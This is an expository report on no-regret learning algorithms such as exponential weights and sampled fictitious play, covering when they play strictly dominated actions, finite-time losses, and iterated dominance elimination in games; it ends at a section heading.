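# Dominated choices and finite-time losses of no-regret learners

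## What expected utility theory requires and what a no-regret learner promises

A no-regret learner is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses from the same menu of actions and whose average payoff, over enough rounds, approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. The idea dates from the statistician James Hannan's work in 1957. Computer scientists and economists have since built a large theory on it, partly because firms now leave repeated decisions to software. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads all use algorithms. Economists can assume that such software satisfies a no-regret guarantee instead of assuming that it is fully rational.

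In economics and much of philosophy, full rationality means following expected utility theory. An agent has stable preferences and consistent beliefs, and picks whatever does best by them. A no-regret learner can meet its guarantee about average performance and still make individual choices that no consistent beliefs could justify.

### Coherent preferences and beliefs

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its standard form in 1944. Their agent compares lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms for these comparisons:

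- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both A and B, in the same proportion, does not reverse the agent's preference between them.

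Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks lotteries by the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Only the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary. For example, suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

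Most choices do not come with known probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this in 1954 by letting the agent choose among acts, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. Savage used a longer list of axioms to derive both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities, which represent the agent's beliefs. In this report, expected utility coherence means choosing as if maximizing the expected value of one fixed utility function under one set of probabilities, updated by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives.

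One family of arguments for obeying the axioms is based on sure losses. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, it will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay to get A back. It now has A again, minus the payment, and the cycle can repeat.

A Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together are certain to lose money, does the same to inconsistent beliefs. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an agent with a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and also 0.51 in its negation. The agent will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the statement is true, and 51 cents for one that returns a dollar if it is false. Together the bets cost $1.02 and return exactly $1. A bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against any betting odds that violate the probability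 axioms but, under suitable restrictions on the bets, not against odds that satisfy them. Related arguments with bets placed at different times support Bayes' rule.

All of this is open to dispute. Many people violate independence when offered the economist Maurice Allais's lotteries. They prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 66 percent chance of $2,400, a 33 percent chance of $2,500 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But when a 66 percent chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, they switch to the riskier one, and many of them see nothing irrational in switching. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an agent with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet. It may also never meet a clever bookmaker. The Dutch book argument is strongest when the agent must bet and the other side wants its money. A learner in a repeated game against a profit-seeking opponent is often close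 to that position.

### Dominated actions and best replies

A strictly dominated action has a lower payoff than some other action, or some fixed mixture of actions, whatever the world or the opponents do. An expected utility maximizer never picks one. If action b has a higher payoff than action a in every state, then weighting the payoffs by the states' probabilities gives b the higher expected payoff, whatever those probabilities are. If instead a mixture has a higher payoff than a in every state, its expected payoff is higher than a's for the same reason. The mixture's expected payoff is an average over its actions, so at least one of them must also have a higher expected payoff than a.

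The converse is less obvious, but it holds in finite games. If no belief makes an action optimal, something dominates it, as Pearce (1984) showed in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, building on a result of the statistician Abraham Wald. (With three or more players, the belief may treat the opponents' moves as correlated.) The dominating alternative may have to be a mixture of actions. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, describe a firm that can bet on one of two technologies, each of which pays 5 if the state of the world favors it and 3 if not. If the firm also has a safe option that pays 3.5 in both states, neither technology dominates it, because each pays only 3 in its bad state. But a coin flip between the technologies has an expected payoff of 4 in both states, so it dominates the safe option. No belief makes the safe option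 optimal either, because whatever odds the firm puts on the two states, the better technology has an expected payoff of at least 4. If the safe option paid 4.5 instead, it would be the best reply of a firm that considers the states equally likely.

So a single choice is undominated exactly when it is rational under some belief. An observer who knows the payoffs can therefore call a dominated choice a mistake without knowing anything about the agent's beliefs.

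A sequence of choices can look dominated even when each choice was sensible. De Oliveira and Lamba give the example of a chief executive who invests 1 unit in a project and then pulls back. This loses 1 in every state, while never investing loses nothing. But the executive may have received good news before the first round and bad news before the second, and responded sensibly to both. If more than two thirds of a population of such firms invest and pull back, however, no pattern of news can explain it. The explanation also requires that the first investment kept open the option of a second. When each round's payoff depends only on that round's choices, and the agent's action has no effect on later rounds, a dominated action is a mistake in the round where it occurs.

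### Regret

The theory of regret does without beliefs altogether. A learner has N actions and plays for T rounds; T is the horizon. In each round t:

1. the learner chooses an action aₜ, possibly at random;
2. it observes the payoff uₜ(a), between 0 and 1, that every action a would have earned;
3. it receives uₜ(aₜ).

The payoffs can come from any source, whether chance or an opponent who knows the algorithm and wants it to fail, as long as the opponent cannot foresee the current round's random draw.

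External regret is the total payoff of the best single fixed action in hindsight minus the learner's total payoff:

External regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(aₜ)

A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose external regret grows more slowly than T against every sequence of payoffs, so that regret divided by T goes to zero. The name is a little misleading, since total regret may grow forever. The regret formula also holds the sequence of payoffs fixed, so it does not account for how an opponent would have reacted if the learner had acted differently.

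Swap regret is a more demanding measure. It is the most the learner could have gained by a rule of the form "each time I played a, play f(a) instead":

Swap regret = max_f Σₜ [uₜ(f(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)]

External regret considers only rules f that replace every action with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret. It can be much larger. Hartline uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. (Adding a constant and rescaling brings these payoffs between 0 and 1 without changing anything that matters.) Suppose the opponent alternates paper and scissors for 100 rounds while the learner alternates scissors and paper. The learner wins 50 rounds and loses 50, for a total of 0. Playing rock throughout would also have totaled 0, paper −350 and scissors −250, so external regret is zero. But the learner faced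 scissors every time it played paper, so replacing paper with rock would have turned 50 losses into 50 wins, which makes swap regret 100.

The learner's own choices had sorted the rounds into two kinds, but it did not use this information. Algorithms with vanishing swap regret also exist, but their guarantees worsen faster as the number of actions grows.

### Exponential weights

The best-known no-regret learner is exponential weights, also called Hedge. It gives each action a weight that grows with its past total payoff Uₜ₋₁(a) and plays actions in proportion to their weights:

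probability of a in round t = exp(η Uₜ₋₁(a)) / Σ_b exp(η Uₜ₋₁(b))

The learning rate η sets how fast the algorithm reacts. With η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, an action's weight doubles each time it pays 1, which makes the arithmetic easy. Hartline's four-round example has two actions:

| Round | Weights before the round | Probabilities | Payoffs | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
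| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 4/5, 1/5 | 0, 1 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 | 1/3 |

The algorithm earns 1.7 in expectation. Playing either action in every round would have earned 2, so expected regret is 0.3. Most of the shortfall comes in round 3, when the first action stops earning and the algorithm still plays it with probability four fifths.

How bad can it get? The textbook answer comes from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, and the proof tracks the sum of all the weights. That sum starts at N. It ends no smaller than the best action's own weight, which is exp(η × the best action's total). On the other side, an inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding implies that in each round the logarithm of the sum rises by at most η times the algorithm's expected payoff, plus η²/8. So the sum can become large only if the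 algorithm itself has been earning well. Putting the two facts together and dividing by η gives

expected external regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is large when η is small, because the algorithm is slow to find the good action, and the second is large when η is large, because the algorithm overreacts to noise. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2).

With two actions and 100 rounds, the bound is about 5.9. With 10,000 rounds it is about 59, ten times as large, but the average per round falls from 0.059 to 0.0059. The number of actions matters much less, since going from 2 to 1,000 only roughly triples the bound.

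The assumptions that the learner knows T and sees every action's payoff are easy to relax. The best learning rate η depends on T, but a learner that does not know T can lower η as it goes. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proved a bound of √(T ln N) for this version, about 41 percent higher than the bound for a known T. A learner that observes only the payoff of the action it took can estimate the others, but this raises the bound to 2.63 √(T N ln N) in the analysis Hartline cites, or about 310 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

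Exponential weights is a mean-based learner, a class that matters when an opponent tries to exploit the learner. Mean-based learners almost never play an action whose past total payoff is clearly below the best action's. For some small number γ that shrinks as the horizon T grows, any action that trails the best by more than γT gets probability at most γ. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and the best fixed η, exponential weights gives an action that trails by 200 points a probability below 1 percent, but one that trails by 20 still gets about 38 percent. Old payoffs count as much as new ones, so the learner keeps playing an action with a long good record for some time after it has turned bad.

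### What happens when every player learns

Suppose several players repeatedly play the same game, each using a no-regret learner. Their play need not converge, but the long-run frequencies of their joint actions satisfy a constraint.

Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known joint distribution and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by ignoring the mediator and always playing one fixed action. It is a correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by replacing any action it is told to play with another. The second condition is stricter because the action a player is told to play may reveal something about what the other players were told.

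Suppose the mediator draws one of the T rounds actually played at random and tells each player what it did in that round. A player who obeys earns, in expectation, its actual average payoff, while a player who ignores the mediator and always plays a earns what a would have averaged over those rounds. For the best such a, the second payoff minus the first is the player's external regret divided by T. So if every player's average external regret goes to zero, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The same argument, with a replacement f(a) for each recommendation a, shows that the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria if every player's average swap regret goes to zero.

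The rock-paper-scissors example shows how the two differ. Playing (scissors, paper) half the time and (paper, scissors) the other half is a coarse correlated equilibrium, since no fixed action earns more than 0 against it. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper knows that the other has scissors and should play rock.

Average play approaches the set, but play in individual rounds need not. If the two players in this game take turns switching to the best reply, starting from rock against scissors, they cycle forever through the six combinations that are not ties. The average over the cycle is a correlated equilibrium, but play never settles. The average need not converge to a single point either. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, note that the set of coarse correlated equilibria is typically large, so knowing that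 play approaches it may reveal very little about what the players will do.

### Why accept the weaker promise

The guarantee's main attraction is that it needs no prior. An expected utility maximizer in a repeated game needs probabilities over everything its opponents might do, including how they respond to its own past actions, whereas exponential weights needs only a list of actions and a range for the payoffs. Exponential weights also takes little computation, since it updates one running total per action each round. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, it is intractable in general, even for two players, to compute a Nash equilibrium, in which players randomize independently and each one's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

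The guarantee, which is due to Hannan, holds against every sequence of payoffs. In *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1999) call a strategy Hannan-consistent if its long-run average payoff is guaranteed to be as high as that of the best reply to the observed frequencies of the others' play. The learner has to randomize to achieve this, because an opponent who can predict its every move can make each one fail.

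Coherence alone does not bound regret. An agent might be certain that, independently of the past, action A pays 1 with probability 0.6 in every round and action B with probability 0.4. These beliefs satisfy the probability axioms, and Bayes' rule never changes them because the agent is certain. If B in fact pays 1 every time and A pays nothing, the agent still plays A, and after 10,000 rounds its regret is 10,000. Exponential weights would have an expected regret of at most about 59. Hartline calls no-regret "a lower bound on rationality", on the ground that rational best response also satisfies it. This is true of a player who best-responds to what the others actually do, but not of every coherent agent, because coherent beliefs can be badly wrong. A no-regret learner's guarantee is weaker than what a well-informed expected utility maximizer achieves, but neither coherence nor no-regret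 implies the other.

Coherence constrains every choice, whereas vanishing regret constrains only a long-run average. Suppose we force a no-regret learner to play a strictly dominated action in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16, ...), and each such action affects only that round. Each forced play adds at most 1 to the learner's regret, so after a million rounds the added regret is at most 1,000, or 0.001 per round, and this per-round bound keeps shrinking. The altered algorithm is therefore still a no-regret learner, although it has made at least 1,000 choices that no belief could justify and will keep making them for as long as it runs.

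## A learner that starts by choosing an action it could have known was worse

Exponential weights plays dominated actions without being forced to. Suppose it has two actions, and the second gives a reward exactly 0.1 lower than the first in every round, whatever else happens. An agent that knew this would always choose the first and lose nothing. Exponential weights starts by choosing each with equal probability, and it takes hundreds of rounds to almost stop choosing the second.

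Let the horizon be 1,000 rounds, and set the learning rate to the value that minimizes the regret bound, η = √(8 ln 2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.074. Before round t the worse action trails by 0.1(t − 1), so the algorithm plays it in that round with probability

1 / (1 + exp(0.1 η (t − 1)))

| Round | Deficit of the worse action | Probability of playing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 101 | 10 | 32% |
| 301 | 30 | 9.7% |
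| 501 | 50 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.06% |

Over the 1,000 rounds these probabilities add up to about 93, which is the expected number of times the algorithm plays the worse action. About 41 of those plays come in the first 100 rounds. Each play loses 0.1, so the expected total loss is about 9.3. The guaranteed upper bound, √(T ln N / 2), is 18.6.

The size of the gap hardly matters. If the worse action pays g less in every round, the sum of the probabilities is close to the integral of 1/(1 + exp(ηgs)) over all s from zero up, which equals ln 2 / (ηg). Each play costs g, so the expected loss is about

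ln 2 / η

and g has dropped out. A smaller gap makes each bad choice cheaper, but the algorithm takes proportionally longer to stop making it. With a gap of 1, it plays the worse action about 9.6 times and loses about 9.6. With a gap of 0.01, 1,000 rounds are too few for the approximation to hold, and the algorithm plays the worse action about 409 times and loses 4.1. If it kept going at the same learning rate for 10,000 rounds, that loss would also reach 9.3.

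The loss of ln 2 / η equals the first of the two terms in the regret bound. The second term, ηT/8, is equally large at this learning rate, but it allows for noise. There is no noise here, so the loss is only half the bound.

The learner makes more bad choices over a longer horizon, because the best fixed learning rate shrinks as T grows and the loss grows in proportion to √T. Exponential weights tuned for 100,000 rounds plays the worse action about 931 times, although its share of the rounds falls from 9.3 percent to 0.9 percent. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, proved that the loss of the fixed-rate version grows like √T even when one action beats every other by the maximum of 1 in every round.

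They also found a simple remedy, which is to start with a high learning rate and lower it in proportion to 1/√t. If payoffs are independent from round to round and the best of N ≥ 3 actions leads every other by at least Δ on average, the expected loss then stays below (4 ln N + 25)/Δ however many rounds are played. In the two-action example, this version would play the worse action about 59 times in total, however long it ran.

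Follow the Leader, which plays whichever action has the best record so far, would make at most one bad choice here, in round 1. But *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) describes a sequence in which the lead changes every round and the current leader always does badly next. Follow the Leader's regret on it is about T/2. Exponential weights adapts more slowly, which protects it against such sequences. The paper's own algorithm, FlipFlop, alternates between Follow the Leader and a self-tuning version of exponential weights. Its regret stays within a constant factor of Follow the Leader's on easy data, and it keeps a worst-case guarantee of order √T.

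### Any finite opening is compatible with vanishing regret

These are results about particular algorithms. The no-regret property alone promises nothing about the first thousand rounds, or the first billion.

Take any no-regret algorithm and any number H. Build a new algorithm that plays a dominated action for H rounds and then starts the original one from scratch. As with the forced plays in square-numbered rounds, each dominated play adds at most 1 to the regret. So, for every sequence of payoffs,

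regret over T rounds ≤ H + the original algorithm's regret over T − H rounds

Both terms, divided by T, go to zero as T grows, so the new algorithm is still a no-regret learner. Its plays of the worse action eventually stop, unlike those in square-numbered rounds, which only became rarer, but they can fill any finite period of observation. A finite record of play can therefore never show whether an algorithm has the no-regret property.

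A bound that holds at a stated horizon is much more informative. In the two-action example, regret is exactly 0.1 times the number of bad plays, so a guarantee that expected regret is at most 18.6 after 1,000 rounds limits the expected number of bad plays to 186. This conversion works only with two actions. With more actions, gains from other choices can offset the losses from dominated ones, so the learner may never stop playing dominated actions.

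### Worse in fact, or dominated given what the agent knows

Whether the 93 bad plays were irrational depends on the information available to the learner, because an action is dominated for an agent only relative to the states of the world the agent considers possible. Suppose the second action is the first plus a fee of 0.1, and whoever set up the learner knew about the fee. Then no belief consistent with that knowledge justifies paying it even once. If nobody knew which action had the higher payoff, the second was worse in fact but not dominated, and tossing a coin in round 1 was reasonable.

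Playing the worse action is harder to excuse in later rounds. Exponential weights receives both payoffs after every round, so it learns nothing extra by playing the worse action. By round 101 that action has lost 100 times in a row, and the algorithm still plays it about a third of the time. A Bayesian who thought the pattern would probably continue would have stopped playing it after round 1. An expected utility maximizer is willing to randomize only when it is indifferent, so to behave like exponential weights throughout, it would have to believe that past payoffs are no guide to which action will do better next. That belief is strange but coherent. So if the learner did not know the payoffs in advance, its 93 bad plays show caution that greatly reduced its payoff, but they do not prove it incoherent.

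When an agent sees only the payoff of the action it took, even a sensible Bayesian deliberately tries options that turn out to be bad. Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a slot machine with several arms that pay off at unknown rates. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved a lower bound on the number of bad tries. Consider any rule whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of the number of rounds n, whatever the arms' true rates. Such a rule must try each inferior arm at least about

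ln n / I

times in expectation, where I measures how easily data from that arm can distinguish its true rate from the best arm's. For arms that pay either 1 or 0, with an inferior rate p and a best rate q,

I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the arms pay off 40 and 50 percent of the time, I is about 0.020. The bound is then about 50 ln n, or roughly 690 tries of the worse arm in a million rounds. Every tenfold increase in n adds about 114 tries.

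The proof compares the real world, where the second arm gives a reward 40 percent of the time, with another world where it does so slightly more than 50 percent of the time and is the better arm. Only trying the second arm gives evidence that distinguishes the two worlds. After m tries, a record typical of the real world is about exp(mI) times less likely in the other. If m is well below ln n / I, that factor is well below n, so a rule that tries the second arm this rarely in the real world would do the same in the other with probability well above 1/n. Whenever that happened in the other world, the rule would choose the worse arm in nearly all n rounds. Its expected number of wrong choices there would therefore grow like a power of n, which contradicts the assumption about the rule.

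The bound applies only in the long run. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) showed that regret at first grows almost linearly, because the agent has too little data to tell the arms apart. The paper also simulated Thompson sampling, a rule that updates beliefs about the arms by Bayes' rule and plays each arm with the probability that it is the best, on a problem with six arms. Its regret stayed below the Lai-Robbins curve unless the horizon was extremely long.

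The bound also does not apply to a Bayesian who is certain from the start which arm is better and so never tries the other. But a Bayesian who does well under all possible rates has to give up some reward to learn which arm is better.

An agent's regret depends on what it already knows. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) studied an agent that knows the two arms' average payoffs but not which arm has which. Its regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the averages, so it does not grow with log n. An agent that also knows which arm is which has no regret, because it has no reason to try the worse arm. Trying that arm can be a sensible experiment for the first agent but would be a dominated choice for the second, and only the dominated choice counts against coherence.

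### Getting rid of the dominated choices

The obvious repair is to delete the actions that are known to be dominated before the learning starts. For each action, a linear program can find the mixture of the others that beats it by the largest margin in the least favorable state. If that margin is positive, the action can go. (The same step would stop a bidder from offering more than an item is worth to it.)

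Deleting dominated actions does not weaken the regret guarantee. In a finite game, some mixture of the surviving actions pays more than a deleted action in every state. The deleted action's total is therefore below the mixture's expected total, which is no higher than the total of the best surviving action. This means the best action in hindsight is never a deleted one, and the bound improves slightly because N is smaller. Deletion requires knowing the payoffs in every state. When they are known, a learner that still plays a dominated action has a design fault that is easy to fix.

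Another repair changes the algorithm. In fictitious play, an old model of learning in games, a player best-responds to the whole record of the others' past moves. This is Follow the Leader applied to a game, so it never picks a dominated action once it has a record to go on, but it is not a no-regret learner. Li and Tewari (2017), in *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent*, analyzed a randomized version. In each round the player

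1. tosses a fair coin for every past round and keeps the rounds that come up heads;
2. picks the action that would have earned the most against the others' moves in those rounds.

Li and Tewari proved that this is a no-regret learner. A strictly dominated action would have earned less than the alternative in every round of any sample, so it can never be the best reply to a nonempty sample. When the sample is empty, their version chooses among all the actions at random. This always happens in round 1, and it happens in round t with probability 2^−(t−1), so the expected number of empty samples is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which is 2. In the two-action example, the player would therefore choose the worse action once in expectation over the whole run, instead of 93 times. The player can avoid even that by deleting the worse action first, or by best-responding to an arbitrary guess when the sample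 is empty.

The guarantee is much weaker, though. Li and Tewari's bound on average regret shrinks almost as fast as the optimal bound as the number of rounds increases, but it grows with N² instead of √(ln N), and its constants are large. With two actions, the bound is trivial until about 240,000 rounds have passed. The learner may perform much better than the bound guarantees.

The player must also toss new coins in every round. If it reuses old tosses, an opponent can work out the player's next move from its last one. Li and Tewari construct a case in which the player's regret is then at least 0.225T − 2.

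Under sampled fictitious play, the player has a belief that justifies each choice, but these beliefs are inconsistent from one round to the next. The player may ignore a past round now, take it into account in the next round and ignore it again after that, which a player who updates by Bayes' rule would never do. So the repair removes dominated choices without making the player a coherent expected utility maximizer.

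### When removing one action makes another dominated

In games, deleting one dominated action can make another action dominated. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2022) illustrates this with George Akerlof's market for used cars. Equal numbers of good, medium and bad cars are worth $1,000, $500 and $0 to buyers, and $800, $400 and $0 to their owners. Buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they rule out any price above the average value of $500. Owners of good cars then leave the market, and the average falls to $250. Owners of medium cars leave next, so only the bad cars remain.

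An action that survives every round of such deletions is called rationalizable. It is a best reply to some belief in which the other players are also rational and expect the same of everyone else. Playing an action that is deleted only in a later round can still be coherent, because it is the right choice for a player who expects the others to play dominated actions. That expectation may be correct while the others are still learning, but the player has not inferred that rational opponents will soon stop playing those actions.

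How long do no-regret learners take to get there? Wu and colleagues built a game to find out, which they call "diamond in the rough". Two players each choose a number from 1 to K. The first player earns its own number if that is at most one above the second player's, and otherwise pays a penalty c. The second player earns its own number if that is no higher than the first player's, and otherwise pays c. (They then scale all payoffs to lie between −1 and 1.) With K = 3, the payoffs to the first and second player are:

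| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 | Second plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −c | 1, −c |
| First plays 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −c |
| First plays 3 | −c, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

For the first player, 2 dominates 1. For the second player, nothing dominates 1 yet, because 2 would incur the penalty if the first player chose 1. Once the first player's 1 is deleted, 2 dominates 1 for the second player as well, so that 1 is deleted too. The first player's 2 is deleted next, and then the second player's. Both players are left with 3, which gives each of them their best outcome. In general, there are 2K − 2 deletions, and both players are left with K.

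For exponential weights, the hard part is getting from the first deletion to the last. The first deletion is easy because a dominated action's deficit grows in every round, so its probability shrinks exponentially. The final outcome is also stable once play gets close to it. *Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging* (Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, 2016) proved that exponential weights converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium of this kind, where each player would lose by deviating, if play starts nearby and the players see their expected payoffs exactly.

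Wu and colleagues proved that this can take at least 3^(K−2) rounds if K is at least 3 and the penalty c is at least 3K². With 20 actions, that is about 387 million rounds. The result covers dual averaging algorithms, in which each action's score is the sum of its past payoffs times learning rates that never increase. These include exponential weights, fictitious play and a form of gradient descent.

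The theorem is worded too strongly. According to it, with probability at least 1/4, one of the players puts zero probability on the equilibrium action K, but exponential weights gives every action positive probability. The proof shows only that the second player's probability of choosing K is at most one half in every round up to 3^(K−2). That is still bad, because at least half the probability goes to actions that are eliminated at some stage.

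The delay occurs because the algorithms still count payoffs from long ago. While the opponent chooses low numbers, repeated penalties give a high number a large deficit. When the opponent moves up, the high number earns only slightly more than the low ones, so erasing the deficit takes a long time. The proof shows that each further step up at least triples the total waiting time.

A guarantee on swap regret does not solve the problem either. Low swap regret should eventually lead both players to choose K, the game's only correlated equilibrium, but Wu and colleagues showed that play can come extremely close to satisfying the equilibrium condition without ever reaching that outcome. With K = c = 10, the best swap-regret guarantee they cite ensures that after 10 trillion rounds, no player could gain more than a billionth per round by replacing its actions. Players can meet that standard while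 earning at most half of what they could and never both choosing 10. This shows only that the guarantee allows such play, but in Wu and colleagues' simulations, algorithms with low swap regret did get stuck on the first few numbers and were still there after 100 million rounds.

*Exp3-DH*, short for "Exp3 with diminishing history", solves this problem by giving old payoffs less weight. It is a version of exponential weights for players who see only their own payoffs. In round t it multiplies the payoff from an earlier round s by about (s/t)^β. With β = 18, a payoff from halfway through the run so far counts about 1/262,000 as much as a new one, so old penalties soon stop mattering. Each further stage of elimination then multiplies the elapsed time by roughly (1 + 8/Δ)^(1/(1+β)), where Δ is the smallest payoff gap in the elimination process. If β is about as large as the number of stages,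 the product of these factors is at most about 1 + 8/Δ. When every player runs the algorithm, the number of rounds needed is therefore polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/Δ. In a simulation with 20 actions and noisy payoffs, five other algorithms completed only five or six of the 38 deletions in 100 million rounds, and Exp3-DH got further than any of them.

But forgetting leaves Exp3-DH without a regret guarantee, as Wang, Kong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games*. They wanted both a regret guarantee and rationalizable play, and they could not get them by first finding all the rationalizable actions and then learning among those. When the payoffs are unknown, deciding whether even one action is rationalizable can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of players, because the answer may depend on every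 combination of the others' moves. With ten players and ten actions each, there are a billion such combinations.

Finding one rationalizable action for each player is much easier. Wang and colleagues start from any combination of actions and repeatedly replace each player's action with a best reply to the other players' previous actions. A best reply to actions that survive k rounds of deletion survives at least k + 1 rounds, so after k passes the actions survive at least k rounds. In the three-action diamond game, if both players start with action 1, they both reach action 3 after four passes.

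From there, a modified exponential weights algorithm learns an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium while avoiding actions that fail the repeated elimination by more than a chosen tolerance. A second version does the same for correlated equilibrium, and both need only polynomially many samples. But the players must coordinate during the search for best replies, with the others holding their actions fixed while one player tries out its own. An opponent with other plans may not do this.

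## Two players who choose only dominated actions and have no regret

When a learner had just two actions, every play of the worse one added 0.1 to its regret, so limiting regret also limited bad plays. In a game between two learners, limiting regret may not limit bad plays at all. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk constructed a game in which both players can choose only strictly dominated actions forever and still have negative regret.

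Each player picks the letter A, the letter B, or a penalized copy of either, written A⁻ and B⁻. A player earns 1 if the two letters match and 0 if they don't, and a copy costs whoever plays it an extra ε. With ε = 0.1, one player's payoffs are as follows, and the other player's table is the same:

| | Other plays A or A⁻ | Other plays B or B⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| A⁻ | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
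| B⁻ | −0.1 | 0.9 |

Whatever the other player does, A yields a payoff 0.1 higher than A⁻, and B yields a payoff 0.1 higher than B⁻. So A strictly dominates A⁻, and B strictly dominates B⁻.

Suppose both players choose A⁻ in odd rounds and B⁻ in even rounds. Their letters always match, so each earns 0.9 a round. A player who always chose A would have matched in only half the rounds and averaged 0.5. The same goes for B, and a fixed copy would have averaged 0.4. After 1,000 rounds each player has 900 and the best fixed action would have earned 500, so external regret is −400. (It is positive only after round 1, when it is 0.1.)

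Yet each player has made 1,000 choices that no belief about the other could justify, and has lost 100 as a result. Either could have avoided this loss on its own by playing A instead of A⁻ and B instead of B⁻. The other player's payoffs would not have changed, because only the letter of an opponent's action affects them.

### Why external regret misses the mistake

Always choosing A would have earned a player 0.1 more than the actual play in odd rounds, but 0.9 less in even rounds, because the other player had moved to B. External regret adds these differences together, so the large loss from failing to match outweighs the small gain from avoiding the penalty. A fixed action cannot change letters when the other player does, so the benchmark never includes the coordination that the players achieve.

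The players must alternate to avoid regret. If both chose A⁻ in every round, each would have earned 1 a round by always choosing A instead, so each player's regret would grow by 0.1 a round.

The players earn 1 − ε a round and the best fixed action earns 1/2, so they have no regret as long as ε is at most 1/2. At that limit they earn half of what they could. The possible loss grows with the number of letters. With ten letters and players who cycle through all of them, a fixed letter matches only a tenth of the time, so the penalty can be as high as 0.9 without causing regret over complete cycles. Each player then earns 0.1 a round out of a possible 1.

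In Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's game, an even mixture of (A⁻, A⁻) and (B⁻, B⁻) is a coarse correlated equilibrium that puts all its probability on dominated actions. *Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978) had already given an example of a coarse correlated equilibrium that puts some probability on a strictly dominated action.

*Coarse correlated equilibrium is too lax* (2024) gives a version of the game in which a match adds 3 to a player's payoff and playing a copy subtracts 1. Players who obey the mediator earn 2, and a player who ignores it earns at most 1.5. A player told to play A⁻ would earn more by playing A, but the equilibrium condition doesn't consider deviations made after hearing the recommendation.

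The example still works if the payoffs change slightly. With ε = 0.1, if each payoff in the table changed by less than 0.05, the copies would still be strictly dominated and regret would still be negative.

This outcome depends on the players having something to gain from coordination. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk note that if neither player has regret, the frequencies of their actions form a Nash equilibrium, which cannot include dominated actions. A short calculation turns this into a bound. Let r₁ and r₂ be the players' average external regrets, and suppose player 1 spends a share w of the rounds on actions that some alternative beats by at least δ.

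1. In the sum r₁ + r₂, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel. What remains is the payoff of player 1's best fixed action against player 2's frequencies, minus the payoff that player 1's frequencies would get against player 2's best fixed action.
2. The first of these is at least δw above what player 1's frequencies would earn against player 2's frequencies, because replacing the dominated actions would gain that much.
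3. The second is no higher than what frequencies would earn against frequencies, because player 2's best fixed action is at least as bad for player 1 as player 2's average behavior.

So w is at most (r₁ + r₂)/δ, which goes to zero when both regrets do. In a zero-sum game, low external regret for both players is enough to rule out persistent dominated play.

### Algorithms built to play this way

So far this is only a pattern of play. Can actual no-regret algorithms, with guarantees against every opponent, produce it?

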